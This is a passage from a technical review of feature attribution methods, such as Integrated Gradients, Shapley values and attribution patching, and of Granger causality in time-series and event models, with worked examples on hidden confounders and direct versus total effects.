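The experiments used five tabular datasets, such as credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three standard image datasets. For each dataset, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks and chose 20 test examples. They varied one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the network's output. They checked whether the attribution scores could predict which direction the output moved, and whether the input was among the fifth of inputs that moved it most.

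IG and Shapley values performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the tabular networks were simpler functions, for which a gradient is informative over a wider range.

The failure to predict direction arose partly because the test took a high positive score to mean that raising the input raises the output. In a linear model with weight w and a baseline of zero, IG equals w times the input, so its sign is wrong whenever the input is negative. The researchers had centred the tabular data on zero, so a large share of the inputs were negative. IG would therefore have failed this test even on a linear model that it describes perfectly, and Shapley values have the same problem. Dividing each score by the input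 minus the baseline would fix it. A baseline of minimum values also avoids it, and IG generally did better with that baseline, though often still not much better than guessing. The theorem is unaffected because it allows the user any rule for interpreting the scores.

None of the eight datasets was a time series. Among sequence models, CAUSE is evidence that trained networks can be far from the worst case, since its IG scores separated true links from absent ones well on all three artificial datasets. Identifying these links is easier than the problem in the theorem, because it means finding which event types matter across a whole dataset, not how the output would change near one history.

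### Querying the model

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. Suppose the output changes by at most one unit per unit of input, and a user wants to detect any change of at least 0.01 when the input moves by up to 0.05. By their formula, a randomly chosen query reveals such a change with a probability of at least 2 × 0.01/0.05 = 0.4. Five queries therefore detect it with a probability of at least 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 per cent, and produce no false positives. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together. For ten inputs, a detection probability above 90 per cent takes about 20,000 queries.

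Some methods for sequence models already work this way, including seq2cause and Sultan and Ombao's comparison of forecast errors. The impossibility theorem does not apply to either, but both still depend on what the researcher substitutes for the missing input.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) extend the criticism to plain gradients. They start from the set of models that a user considers possible and ask whether an explanation narrows down the predictions those models could make on other inputs. If the set contains all differentiable functions, a gradient does not narrow them down, because a function can have any slope at one point and then turn sharply. The result also holds for any finite number of explanations.

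Gradients become informative when the user knows that the model's slopes and curvature are small. If the slope at the input is 1 and the second derivative never exceeds 2 in size, raising the input by 0.1 changes the output by between 0.09 and 0.11. Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations are useful only for functions that are already simple in some sense. The gradient penalties described under position one push a network toward such functions during training, but penalizing slopes does not guarantee low curvature.

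### Three models of one series

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* makes a different complaint. Its concern is that attributions reflect how a network would treat inputs that never occur. The paper compares three forecasters that use the last two values of a series, x₁ and then x₂:

f₁ = βx₂
f₂ = βx₂ + γx₁
f₃ = βx₂ + γ(x₂ − δx₁)

The models f₁ and f₃ from the first section give the same forecasts on every possible observation if x₂ always equals δx₁. The published scores are consistent with γ = δ = 0.5 and a standard normal x₁. With β = 1 as well, the models behave as follows at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.

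| | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Forecast if x₁ alone rises to 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| IG for x₁, baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Average absolute IG for x₁ in the paper | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The last row follows from the gradients for x₁, which are 0.5 under f₂ and −0.25 under f₃. Multiplying their absolute values by 0.80, the average absolute value of a standard normal variable, gives 0.40 and 0.20.

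The paper counts the 0.20 as an error under a standard called DAG-faithfulness. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of arrows without loops. The model's graph has an arrow from an input to the forecast if the forecast depends on that input given all the other inputs, when the inputs follow the data distribution. This applies Granger's idea to the model's forecast instead of the next value of the series. An attribution method is DAG-faithful if thresholding its scores gives links that imply the same independences as the model's graph.

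The paper reduces this standard to two conditions. Models that agree on the data support must get the same attributions, and an input must get zero attribution if the forecast is independent of it given the other inputs. IG violates the first condition, since f₁ and f₃ get different scores. A better baseline would not help, because the baseline (0, 0) and every point on the path from it to the observation already satisfy x₂ = δx₁. IG leaves the data support only because each gradient measures the effect of changing one input while the other stays fixed.

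Whether 0.20 is an error depends on the question. Granger causality concerns only forecasts on data that can occur, where x₁ adds nothing once x₂ is known, so a link from x₁ would be false. But if the question is what f₃ does when x₁ alone changes, perhaps because a sensor has failed, the answer should be nonzero. The forecast falls from 1 to 0.5 when x₁ rises from 2 to 4, and a gradient of −0.25 describes that correctly.

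The standard also has trouble with its own example. The paper evaluates f₂ on a process in which x₂ equals δx₁ plus noise, so x₁ contains information that x₂ lacks. On the exact process, f₂ is 2x₂, and x₁ should get zero there too. But x₂ is equally redundant, because x₁ determines it. By the paper's definition, neither input has an arrow to the forecast under any of the three models, so both should get zero even though the forecast varies with them. We cannot use conditional independence to tell which input the model uses when the two determine each other exactly.

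Other methods make different mistakes on the three models. By the paper's criterion, the score for x₁ should be zero under f₁, positive under f₂ and zero under f₃.

| Method | f₁ | f₂ | f₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP (Shapley values) | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| ShapTime (Shapley values adapted to time series) | 1.27 | 1.60 | 1.80 |
| FIT and WinIT | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
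| Dynamask | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

FIT and WinIT replace an input with a value that is plausible given other inputs. They avoid the disputed score under f₃ but miss the real dependence in f₂. Dynamask, which blurs parts of the series, passes all three tests only if 0.01 counts as a detection.

The paper's general theorem about Shapley values is less convincing than this table. Its proof sketch uses a model like f₁ and includes the claim that both versions of Shapley values give x₁ a nonzero score. Only the observing version does, as the body mass index example in the first section showed and the KernelSHAP score of 0.00 confirms.

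A user who wants to drop an input from a model may need the behaviour that DAG-faithfulness excludes. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) proves that a small average Shapley score justifies dropping an input if the scores come from an extended distribution in which the inputs vary independently. An input with a larger score may also be safe to drop. For example, x₁ would get a clearly nonzero score under f₃ on that distribution, although replacing f₃ with f₁ changes no forecast on real data.

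### Redundant inputs and suppressors

Two networks trained on the same data could resemble f₁ and f₃. *The Attribution Impossibility* formalizes this kind of ambiguity in a theorem about rankings.

When inputs are nearly interchangeable for prediction, equally accurate models can differ in which ones they rely on most. A ranking faithful to each model then changes from one model to the next, so no ranking of all the inputs can be both faithful and stable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proposes averaging over many models, which makes the scores stable but leaves the interchangeable inputs unranked relative to one another.

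*Explainable AI needs formalization* objects that IG and Shapley values give credit to suppressors, inputs that have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference, a second records only the interference, and the next value of Y equals the signal. The best forecast is the first reading minus the second. IG gives the second sensor a nonzero score, although its readings are uncorrelated with Y.

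That score is correct for a Granger analysis. If signal and interference both have variance 1, the best linear forecast from the first sensor alone has an error variance of 0.5, and adding the second sensor reduces it to zero. The second sensor therefore Granger-causes Y, given the first. But changing the interference would not change Y, so the score does not measure an intervention effect on Y.

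### IG as a causal effect inside the network

Some researchers defend a causal reading of IG by applying it to effects within the model rather than in the world. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu et al., 2021) points out that a neural network is a closed system. A researcher can observe every variable in it and set each one to any value, so hidden common causes are not a problem.

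Suppose we raise one input or neuron by a tiny amount ε and hold the others fixed. The gradient in the IG formula is the resulting change in output divided by ε, in the limit as ε goes to zero. IG averages these gradients along its path, and Geiger and colleagues conclude that it can be interpreted unambiguously as an average of small causal effects on the network's output.

This is compatible with the impossibility theorem. In the earlier table, model B's score of 1 is exactly the effect of moving its input from 0 to 1. It would be a mistake to use that score to predict what happens when the input rises from 1 to 1.1.

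Completeness extends the causal reading to whole layers. Suppose a researcher runs a network on two sentences and uses the second sentence's activations in one layer as the baseline for the first sentence's. If the rest of the computation depends only on that layer, the IG scores sum to the output for the first sentence minus the output after swapping in the second sentence's activations. This sum is the exact effect of the swap, with the sign reversed. Running the network twice would give the same number with less computation, so the reason to use IG is to divide the effect among individual neurons.

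That division may not match the effects of swapping neurons one at a time, because IG splits joint effects between neurons, as it did between the drug and the kidney condition.

A correct score can also leave out how the network reaches its answer. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that adds 3, 4, 5 and 2. One neuron computes 3 + 4 and another computes 5 + 2, so both hold 7 and get an IG score of 7. To tell them apart, the researchers swap activations between runs on different inputs and check whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts.

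The defence is most useful when the network itself is the system of interest. When researchers want to know why a language model gave an answer, swapping its activations is a real intervention on the system they are studying. In a network that forecasts hospital admissions, the same swap affects the forecast but not any patient's health.

### Gradients as substitutes for swaps

Activation patching swaps one component's activation at a time, so it requires a separate run for each component. Researchers often use a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each component's gradient by the difference between its two activations. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes the known problem that the gradient underestimates the effect of even an important connection where the output is locally flat. The flat-topped function in the first section showed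 the same problem, and IG is again the usual remedy.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured how large the errors are. If a is the original activation, δ the change and M the output, then

real effect = gradient × δ + ½ δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H contains the second derivatives of M with respect to a. For M = a² and a change from 1 to 3, the real effect is 8. The gradient at 1 is 2, which gives an estimate of 4, and the second term supplies the missing 4.

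They found that most of the error comes from the layers after the component. The curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction computes the second term directly, optionally in several small steps. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest real effects, as a percentage of the range of real effects. In the names task, the model must complete a sentence with the right name.

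| Model and task | One gradient | IG, 10 steps | Curvature correction, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 17.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 40.6 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 63.9 | 64.4 |

IG removes most of the error in the first two rows but much less in the others. This is surprising because IG here moves one component at a time, so by completeness the exact integral equals the effect of the swap, and any error should shrink as the number of steps grows. IG and the curvature correction level off at nearly the same error, which suggests that the remaining error comes from something other than a coarse approximation. The gradients and the swaps may measure slightly different changes.

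Errors of this size can alter conclusions about how a network works. One attention head in GPT-2, already known to detect repeated words, ranked seventh by its real effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated that effect by a factor of 4.4. Zhang and Wang propose flagging a component when the second term exceeds 30 per cent of the first-order estimate. In one test this caught 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, though only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates had errors that large. IG requires too much computation to use everywhere. For models with eight billion parameters or more, applying it to each attention head would take one graphics processor about 25 days per task.

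Other work from 2026 also finds that reliability varies between networks. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation between gradient estimates and the effects of real swaps (r = 0.089) in one model that controls robots from images and instructions. For one type of change, the estimate was strongly positive while the real effect was negative. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that components with higher gradient estimates tended to have smaller real effects in small, fully trained transformers. It uses IG instead of these estimates.

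Taking a single gradient halfway through the swap requires less computation. In the example of M = a², the gradient at the midpoint is 4, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives the exact effect, 8. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) found that midpoint gradients came close to the real effect at the point where the network reads out its answer.

### Matryoshka attribution

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn the scores by training instead of calculating them from a fixed formula. Every component starts with a score of zero. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and converts the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that sum to k. A component with weight 1 keeps its own activation, one with weight 0 receives the activation from a different input, and one in between gets a mixture of the two. The method then adjusts the scores so that the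 network better preserves its original behaviour. Because k varies, the final ranking can supply a subset of any size, with each smaller subset contained in the larger ones.

After one step of ordinary gradient descent, the method's expected scores are proportional to a version of IG that weights the gradients by 6t(1 − t) and subtracts the average over all components. Here t runs from 0, where every component is swapped, to 1, where none are, so the middle of the path counts most. Later steps depart from IG because their gradients come from networks in which some components are mostly swapped and others mostly intact.

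Arora and colleagues give two reasons why the impossibility theorem does not apply. The first is that the method is neither complete nor linear. It is not complete because adding the same number to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the scores cannot be required to sum to a difference in output. The second reason, which they consider more important, is that the user chooses the loss, so training optimises the task directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended.

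The method scored 5.6 on the official ranking of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps only the top-ranked components intact, swaps the rest, and measures how much of the model's original preference for the right answer survives. That preference has no upper limit, so a subset of components can score above 1 by exaggerating it, and the method's higher score does not mean it was nearly three times as accurate as the runner-up. Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure of whether small subsets still produce the right answer. On that measure, their method beat IG or came close behind it, depending on the component type.

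An attribution method that the theorem does not cover may still produce scores that are unsuited to some questions about the model. The training loss, much like the benchmark, rewards scores that correctly rank which components to keep when others are swapped. A user who wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one input would need a different loss, or could query the model directly.

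## First dispute: hidden common causes

In the earlier examples with a hidden shock, even a perfect predictor gave a misleading score to a series that the shock influenced. With three series, a hidden cause can also produce a false score for a series it does not directly affect.

### When a prediction is also an effect

Eichler and Didelez start from the whole system, meaning every relevant series, recorded or not. Their definition of an intervention, given in the first section, excludes some real actions. An interest rate rise that a central bank announces a month ahead does not qualify, because markets react before the rate changes, and an intervention must leave earlier values unchanged. A drug trial does not qualify if patients who know they are taking the drug also change their diet, because the trial then affects their health through diet as well as through the drug.

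They then draw a graph of the whole system, with an arrow from one series to another if the first Granger-causes the second given all the rest. If no arrow runs from a to b, setting a has no effect on b one step later. If no chain of arrows leads from a to b, setting a has no effect on b at any later step. An arrow that is present is only "potentially causal", because it counts as causal only if someone can carry out the intervention and the graph includes everything relevant.

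A real record rarely covers the whole system, so a missing arrow between recorded series is weaker evidence that one does not affect the other. In the earlier system with a hidden shock, an effect of −0.5 from X to Y and a hidden influence of 1 would cancel exactly. X would then not help forecast Y, even though changing X would change Y.

Eichler and Didelez's back-door criterion gives conditions under which an incomplete record is enough to calculate an intervention's effect. A back-door path from a to b is a connection that does not start with an arrow out of a, so it can make the two series move together even if a has no effect on b. The record is sufficient if it blocks every back-door path that ends with an arrow into b or into something that influences b. Recording a series blocks the paths that run through it, unless two arrows meet head to head at that series, in which case recording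 it opens the path. When the criterion holds, the effect of the intervention is the forecast of b with a set to the chosen value, averaged over everything else.

### A misleading score and a correct effect

One of Eichler and Didelez's examples shows how far an attribution and an intervention effect can diverge in the same model. To make it concrete, let X3 be a shop's daily advertising, X2 its visitors and X1 its sales, each measured as a deviation from its average. Z is an unrecorded shock to consumer demand, which brings in visitors the next day and raises sales the day after:

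X1(t) = Z(t−2) + 0.5 X2(t−1) + e1(t)

X2(t) = Z(t−1) + 0.8 X3(t−1) + e2(t)

X3(t) = c X2(t−1) + e3(t)

Z and the noise terms e1, e2 and e3 are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The shop may adjust its advertising to visitor numbers, but the strength c of this feedback does not affect the results below.

A good forecast of today's sales needs an estimate of Z(t−2). Yesterday's visitors minus the part due to advertising, X2(t−1) − 0.8 X3(t−2), equals Z(t−2) plus noise with the same variance, so the best guess of Z(t−2) is half of that difference. The best forecast of sales is therefore

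0.5 X2(t−1) + 0.5 [X2(t−1) − 0.8 X3(t−2)] = 1.0 X2(t−1) − 0.4 X3(t−2)

With every input at 1 and a baseline of zero, IG returns exactly these two weights.

| Quantity | From the perfect model | In the real system |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect of visitors on the next day's sales | 1.0 (IG) | 0.5 |
| Direct effect of advertising on sales two days later | −0.4 (IG) | 0 |
| Total effect of advertising on sales two days later | 0.4 (forecast run forward) | 0.4 |

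The weight of −0.4 on advertising improves the forecast. If two days had the same number of visitors, hidden demand probably drew fewer of them on the day that followed heavier advertising, so that day's visitors will buy less. Without the advertising record, the variance of the forecast error would rise from 1.5 to about 1.62. Advertising is therefore a Granger cause of sales given the other recorded series. An analyst who wants only Granger causes is right to report the link, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that advertising discourages customers from buying.

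The same network gives the correct effect of advertising if the user runs its forecasts forward. Setting advertising to 1 raises the next day's forecast of visitors by 0.8. The forecast of sales one day later then changes by 1.0 × 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, which equals the true effect, 0.8 × 0.5. The weight of 1.0 on visitors is too high because it includes the effect of hidden demand, and the −0.4 removes the excess for visitors brought in by the advertising.

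The graph shows why this works. Z and advertising both have arrows into visitors, so recording visitors opens a path from advertising through Z to sales, and this path produces the −0.4. It is not a back-door path, because it starts with an arrow out of advertising. The only back-door paths from advertising start with the feedback from visitors, and recording visitors blocks them.

The back-door path through Z stays open for visitors. If the shop paid people to come in, the network's forecast would put the effect on sales at 1.0, when the true effect is 0.5. The same trained model can therefore predict the effect of one intervention correctly and that of another incorrectly.

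### The front-door route

In another example from Eichler and Didelez, running the forecast forward gives the wrong answer. Suppose that the shop tends to advertise when a competitor holds a sale, and that the competitor's sale reduces the shop's own sales two days later. Z now stands for the competitor's sale and has a correlation of 0.5 with advertising:

X1(t) = −0.8 Z(t−2) + 1.0 X2(t−1) + e1(t)

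X2(t) = 0.8 X3(t−1) + e2(t)

X3(t) = e3(t)

The best guess of Z from advertising is 0.5 X3, so the best forecast of sales is again 1.0 X2(t−1) − 0.4 X3(t−2). The forecast of visitors and all the IG scores are also unchanged. But advertising now raises sales by 0.8 × 1.0 = 0.8, while running the forecast forward still gives an effect of 0.4.

The back-door criterion fails here because no recorded series blocks the path from advertising through the competitor's sale to the shop's sales. The user can still compute the effect with the front-door criterion, which applies when recorded series carry the entire effect and the record is enough to identify each stage of it. Visitors carry the whole effect of advertising, no hidden variable affects both advertising and visitors, and the record of advertising blocks the back-door path from visitors to sales. The user can therefore multiply the two stages,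 0.8 and 1.0, and ignore the −0.4.

If the first system has no feedback from visitors to advertising, the two systems can produce recorded data with the same distribution, given suitable noise variances. The user then cannot tell from the data whether to include the −0.4 or ignore it. They have to know where the hidden variable enters, but not its values or strength.

### Hidden causes of events

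Hidden common causes also mislead Granger analyses of event streams. Meek, in *Toward Learning Graphical and Causal Process Models*, considers an unrecorded event type that triggers two recorded ones. For example, a worn bearing might set off both vibration and temperature alarms. Each kind of alarm helps predict the other, so a Granger analysis draws arrows in both directions even though neither alarm causes the other.

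Meek uses this pattern to determine when an arrow is causal. If a helps to predict b but b does not help to predict a, then a is a cause of b, provided no alternative path leads from a to b through other event types joined by two-way arrows. Some two-way arrows are also informative. Suppose a and b help to predict each other, as do b and c. If a and c do not help to predict each other when the analyst ignores b, then both pairs have hidden common causes, and b is not a direct cause of a or c. If instead a stops helping to predict c once the analyst knows the history of b, then b is a cause of c.

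These rules assume a perfect test of whether one series' history matters for another. They also assume that every connection in the true graph produces a dependence in the data, which excludes some ordinary delays. In the earlier system where a hidden shock reached X one step before Y, X helped predict Y but Y did not help predict X. Under Meek's rule, X would count as a cause of Y, although it had no effect on Y. A one-way arrow is therefore weak evidence of causation if a hidden cause could plausibly reach one series before the other.

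The timing of a hidden influence also determines whether it matters for forecasts. Wang and colleagues note that their theorem, which recovers the causal graph from a good predictor's gradients, still holds when a hidden influence is new at every step and acts on all the series at the same time. Past data can't help predict the next value of such an influence. Hidden demand in the shop example is also new every day, but it affects the number of visitors before it affects sales, so the number of visitors helps predict later sales.

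### Hidden variables in the transformer experiments

Wang and colleagues tested their transformer on simulated linear data with up to ten hidden variables. They conclude that the transformer tends to learn spurious links and performs worse as hidden variables are added. In the table, the numbers of true links and of PCMCI's false links were calculated from the published precision, recall and error counts.

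| Hidden variables | True links among recorded series | Transformer precision | PCMCI false links | DYNOTEARS precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 0.91 | 25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 23 | 0.76 | 31 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 20 | 0.67 | 35 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 13 | 0.44 | 53 | 1.00 |

The transformer's decline does not support this conclusion. The top-three rule makes it report 30 links whatever the data, and it found every true link in all four settings. With only 13 true links left, the other 17 had to be false, so even a perfect ranking would have had a precision of 0.44. The number of true links probably fell because hidden variables replaced some recorded parents.

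PCMCI gives better evidence that hidden variables create false links, because the number of links it reports is not fixed. Its false links doubled while the true links halved. DYNOTEARS reported no false links in any setting and found about nine in ten of the true ones. Wang and colleagues credit the sparsity of such methods, meaning their bias toward graphs with few links. That bias would remove false links if they are weaker than the real ones, as they may have been in these simulations. It would not have removed the −0.4 link in the shop example without also risking the removal of real links of similar strength.

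To address this, Wang and colleagues pass the transformer's graph to L-PCMCI, a variant of PCMCI that allows for hidden variables. L-PCMCI is slow when it has to consider every possible link, and the transformer's graph shortens its search considerably. The combination was substantially more accurate than the transformer alone, though some of the improvement may have come from deleting the surplus links that the top-three rule had forced into the graph. L-PCMCI searches only among the transformer's links, so it cannot restore a real link that the transformer missed.

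### Learning from unlabelled interventions

Data from several environments, such as regions or factories, can provide information that a single record lacks. An intervention in one environment may change how strongly one series affects another there, even if nobody recorded which link changed. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2024; not the group that developed CAUSE) use such changes to learn a Granger graph in *Learning Flexible Time-windowed Granger Causality Integrating Heterogeneous Interventional Time Series Data*. Their network has one set of weights shared by all environments and a separate set for each. A penalty pushes most of the environment-specific weights to zero, so a weight that stays nonzero indicates an intervention on the corresponding link.

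This method has no term for hidden causes. If a hidden cause creates the same false link everywhere, the link ends up in the shared weights. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, add such a term in a method called GRACE. In its linear version, the forecast for environment k is

X(t+1) = W₀ [X(t), Z_k(t)] + W_k X(t)

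where W₀ holds the shared weights, W_k holds the changes due to interventions in environment k, and Z_k(t) holds values that the method learns for the hidden variables. Further penalties keep the graph sparse and the hidden values small.

Researchers often take a relation that is stable across environments as a sign of causation. GRACE's developers argue that stability alone is not enough, because a hidden cause can be just as stable. For a given link, the coefficient that a regression finds in environment k is

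a_k = w + g + d_k

where w is the real effect, g is the contribution of hidden causes, and d_k is the change due to an intervention. If nobody intervenes, a real effect of 0.5 and a purely hidden contribution of 0.5 both give a coefficient of 0.5 in every environment. Adding more environments of the same kind would not separate them.

Suppose now that a promotion in one of five regions reduces the real effect to 0.05. The real link's coefficient changes in that region, while the false link's coefficient stays at 0.5. According to GRACE's main theorem, in the linear case with unlimited data, the method identifies which environments had an intervention on a link if at least one but fewer than half of them did. The change in the coefficient must also exceed Nλ/(N − q), where N is the number of environments, q is the number with an intervention on that link, and λ is the penalty strength. With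 N = 5, q = 1 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is 0.125, well below the change of 0.45.

The theorem establishes that a link exists, but not how strong it is. If a coefficient is 0.9 in four regions and 0.4 in the fifth, the real effect in the four could be 0.9, or 0.5 with a hidden contribution of 0.4. The learned hidden values are meant to absorb that contribution, but the theorem does not guarantee that they do.

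A change in a coefficient is evidence of a real link under two assumptions: interventions may alter existing links but not create new ones, and the hidden contribution g is the same in every environment. The GRACE paper acknowledges that the second assumption can fail even when the hidden cause acts in the same way everywhere. In the earlier system, where a hidden shock drove both X and Y and X had no effect on Y, the false coefficient was 0.5. If a promotion doubled the variance of X in one region without changing the shock, the false coefficient there would fall to 0.25. GRACE could then misclassify the change as an intervention on a real link.

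The simulation results are consistent with the theorem about what a contrast between environments can show. In a test with strong confounding, the contrast was 0.263 for a real link with an intervention, above a noise level of 0.127. It was 0.057 for a real link without an intervention and between 0.025 and 0.081 for false links, so it could not distinguish a real link without an intervention from a false one. In another test with five environments, interventions reduced one link from 0.5 to 0.05. The shared estimate was 0.49 with one altered environment and 0.36 with two, but it fell to 0.07 with three, because the altered environments were then the majority.

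GRACE reached a perfect AUC of 1.00 on both linear and nonlinear artificial data, but those data had only five series and followed the method's assumptions. When the recorded series could influence the hidden one, contrary to the model's assumptions, strong feedback reduced the area under the precision–recall curve from nearly 1 to 0.32.

A harder test used data from the Tennessee Eastman Process, a chemical-plant benchmark, with a common cause removed. On data from normal operation, GRACE had an AUC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for the next-best method. When the researchers added plant faults as further environments, the figures rose to 0.81 and 0.75. GRACE's lead was larger without the faults, so its treatment of hidden variables probably contributed more to it than the contrast between environments did. Removing the hidden-variable component also caused the largest drop in AUC.

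On German river data with an upstream common cause removed, GRACE scored 0.90 and the next-best method 0.86. On records that combined dry and flood periods, its lead was negligible (0.783 against 0.780). The researchers use floods and plant faults as substitutes for interventions and do not claim to have validated the detection of real interventions. A flood may change many links and the hidden conditions behind them at once, so it may not satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

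### Same-time effects and coarse sampling

In the earlier example of monthly interest rates and share prices, a same-time effect made the predictor rely on an old value of the true cause. It can also make the predictor rely on a different series. Suppose that D affects A one step later, and A affects B within the same step:

A(t) = D(t−1) + noise

B(t) = A(t) + noise

A network given only past values cannot use A(t), so it predicts B(t) from D(t−1). The attribution shows a direct link from D to B and none from A to B. The direct link from D is false, because D influences B only through A.

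Wang and colleagues tested the remedy mentioned earlier, a second algorithm that can handle same-time effects, such as PCMCI+. They gave it the transformer's graph with every possible same-time link added, and the graph it produced was more accurate than the transformer's.

In their graphs, Eichler and Didelez draw a dashed line between two series whose next values remain dependent given the whole recorded past, and they name hidden variables as one possible reason. In a linear Gaussian system, a user can look for this dependence by checking whether the network's forecast errors for different series are correlated. But uncorrelated errors do not rule out a hidden cause. In the shop example, the errors of the best forecasts are independent because hidden demand affects visitors and sales on different days.

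Coarse sampling can remove real links and create false ones at the same time. Let C be white noise with variance 1 that affects A after one step and B after three:

A(t) = C(t−1) + noise

B(t) = C(t−3) + noise

If the record includes every step, C(t−3) gives the best forecast of B(t) and A adds nothing. Now suppose the record includes only every second step. The network's inputs for forecasting B(t) then include C(t−2) and C(t−4), but not C(t−3). They do include A(t−2), which equals C(t−3) plus noise. If that noise also has variance 1, the best forecast of B(t) is 0.5 A(t−2).

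The attribution then shows a link from A to B, although changing A would not affect B, and no link from C, the real cause. A longer record at the same sampling rate would only increase the network's confidence in the false link. Neural point processes can avoid this problem when they use exact event times, but not if the log rounds those times to the nearest hour or day.

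## Second dispute: which effect does a score measure?

Even if the record is complete, with no hidden common causes and no same-time effects, attributions, Granger tests and intervention effects can disagree about the same pair of variables. They differ in what stays fixed when one event changes and in how they treat causes that act together.

### A chain of three events

In a factory, alarms prompt inspections, and inspections prompt the replacement of parts. Let these events follow a Hawkes process, in which past events add to future rates. Each alarm (type 1) triggers 0.5 inspections (type 2) on average, and each inspection triggers 0.4 replacements (type 3). An alarm never triggers a replacement directly. The matrix Φ collects these averages, with the triggering event in the column and the triggered event in the row:

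| Φ | Alarm | Inspection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspections | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Replacements | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Φ counts the events that one event triggers directly, Φ² counts the events that those trigger in turn, and so on. Adding up all the generations, with the identity matrix I for the original event, gives

I + Φ + Φ² + Φ³ + … = (I − Φ)⁻¹

Here Φ² has a single nonzero entry, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, for the replacements that an alarm brings about through an inspection. Φ³ is zero because a replacement triggers nothing. The inverse is therefore:

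| (I − Φ)⁻¹ | Alarm | Inspection | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Inspections | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Replacements | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1 |

An alarm's direct effect on replacements is 0 (first table), and its total effect is 0.2 (second table). Silencing 100 alarms would prevent 50 inspections and 20 replacements on average. This causal reading requires that an injected event set off the same kind of cascade as one that occurs naturally, as Mogensen, Aalen and Strohmaier (2023) state in *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis*. Deleting an event from the model also removes its offspring, which *Hawkes graphs* (2016) gives as a simple reason to think of the averages as causal.

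An attribution on a perfect network gives the direct effect. The rate of replacements is a base rate plus contributions from past inspections, with no term for alarms, so alarms get an IG score of zero. CAUSE adds up an event's contributions to all later predictions, but each prediction is conditioned on the inspections so far, so the sum still omits the alarm's effect through the inspection it prompted.

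A Granger test gives the same answer, because alarms trigger no replacements directly. More generally, Angelis, Quinzan and colleagues (2023), in *Double Machine Learning Based Structure Identification from Temporal Data*, prove that in regular time series, one series has a direct effect on a target exactly when it Granger-causes the target. A series has a direct effect if setting its past to different values, while holding the past of all other series fixed, changes the distribution of the target. They assume that the target is a function of past recorded values plus independent noise, that causes never follow their effects, and that nothing affects the target within the same time step.

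The ATE that Gao and colleagues define is an intervention effect, but it is also zero here by their Theorem 1, because it leaves the inspections in place. They also offer a cumulative version, which adds up the outcome's rate over a future window. But they compute it as if no other events occurred in that window, so it too omits the inspection. Positions one and three therefore agree on this pair, and neither gives the 0.2 that a manager needs to decide whether to silence the alarms.

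In the shop example, the user can get the total effect from the same network by adding an alarm to the history, letting the network generate the events that follow, and counting the replacements. Over many runs with and without the alarm, the average difference in replacements approaches 0.2 if the network has learned the true rates.

Whether an effect counts as direct also depends on which events were recorded. If the factory did not log inspections, the direct effect of an alarm on replacements would be 0.2. The size of a direct effect depends on the convention used. Suppose each inspection triggers 0.2 follow-up inspections, so that an alarm leads to 0.5/(1 − 0.2) = 0.625 inspections in all. Mogensen and colleagues would report 0.625 as the direct effect of an alarm on inspections, while the corresponding entry of Φ would still be 0.5.

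One could also ask what share of replacements the alarms account for, and *Hawkes processes in finance* (2015) gives formulas for estimating such shares. If the factory has two alarms and one replacement a day, alarms account for 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 replacements a day, or 40 per cent. Halving the number of alarms would lower that share, even though each alarm's effect would stay the same.

Multiplying the effects along the chain works because this model only adds effects. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes a case from the philosopher Ned Hall where multiplying fails. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would have lived without it too. The boulder's direct effect is deadly if the hiker stays standing, but its total effect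 on survival is zero.

Mueller expects many such cases inside neural networks, where components are connected by many routes. In the small language model Pythia-70M, earlier researchers had found a component that helps continue numbered lists, but they could not see where its information came from because their method kept only components that affected the final output. When Mueller used that component's activation as the outcome instead, the same method traced it back to components that detect particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences.

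### One pulse or a lasting change

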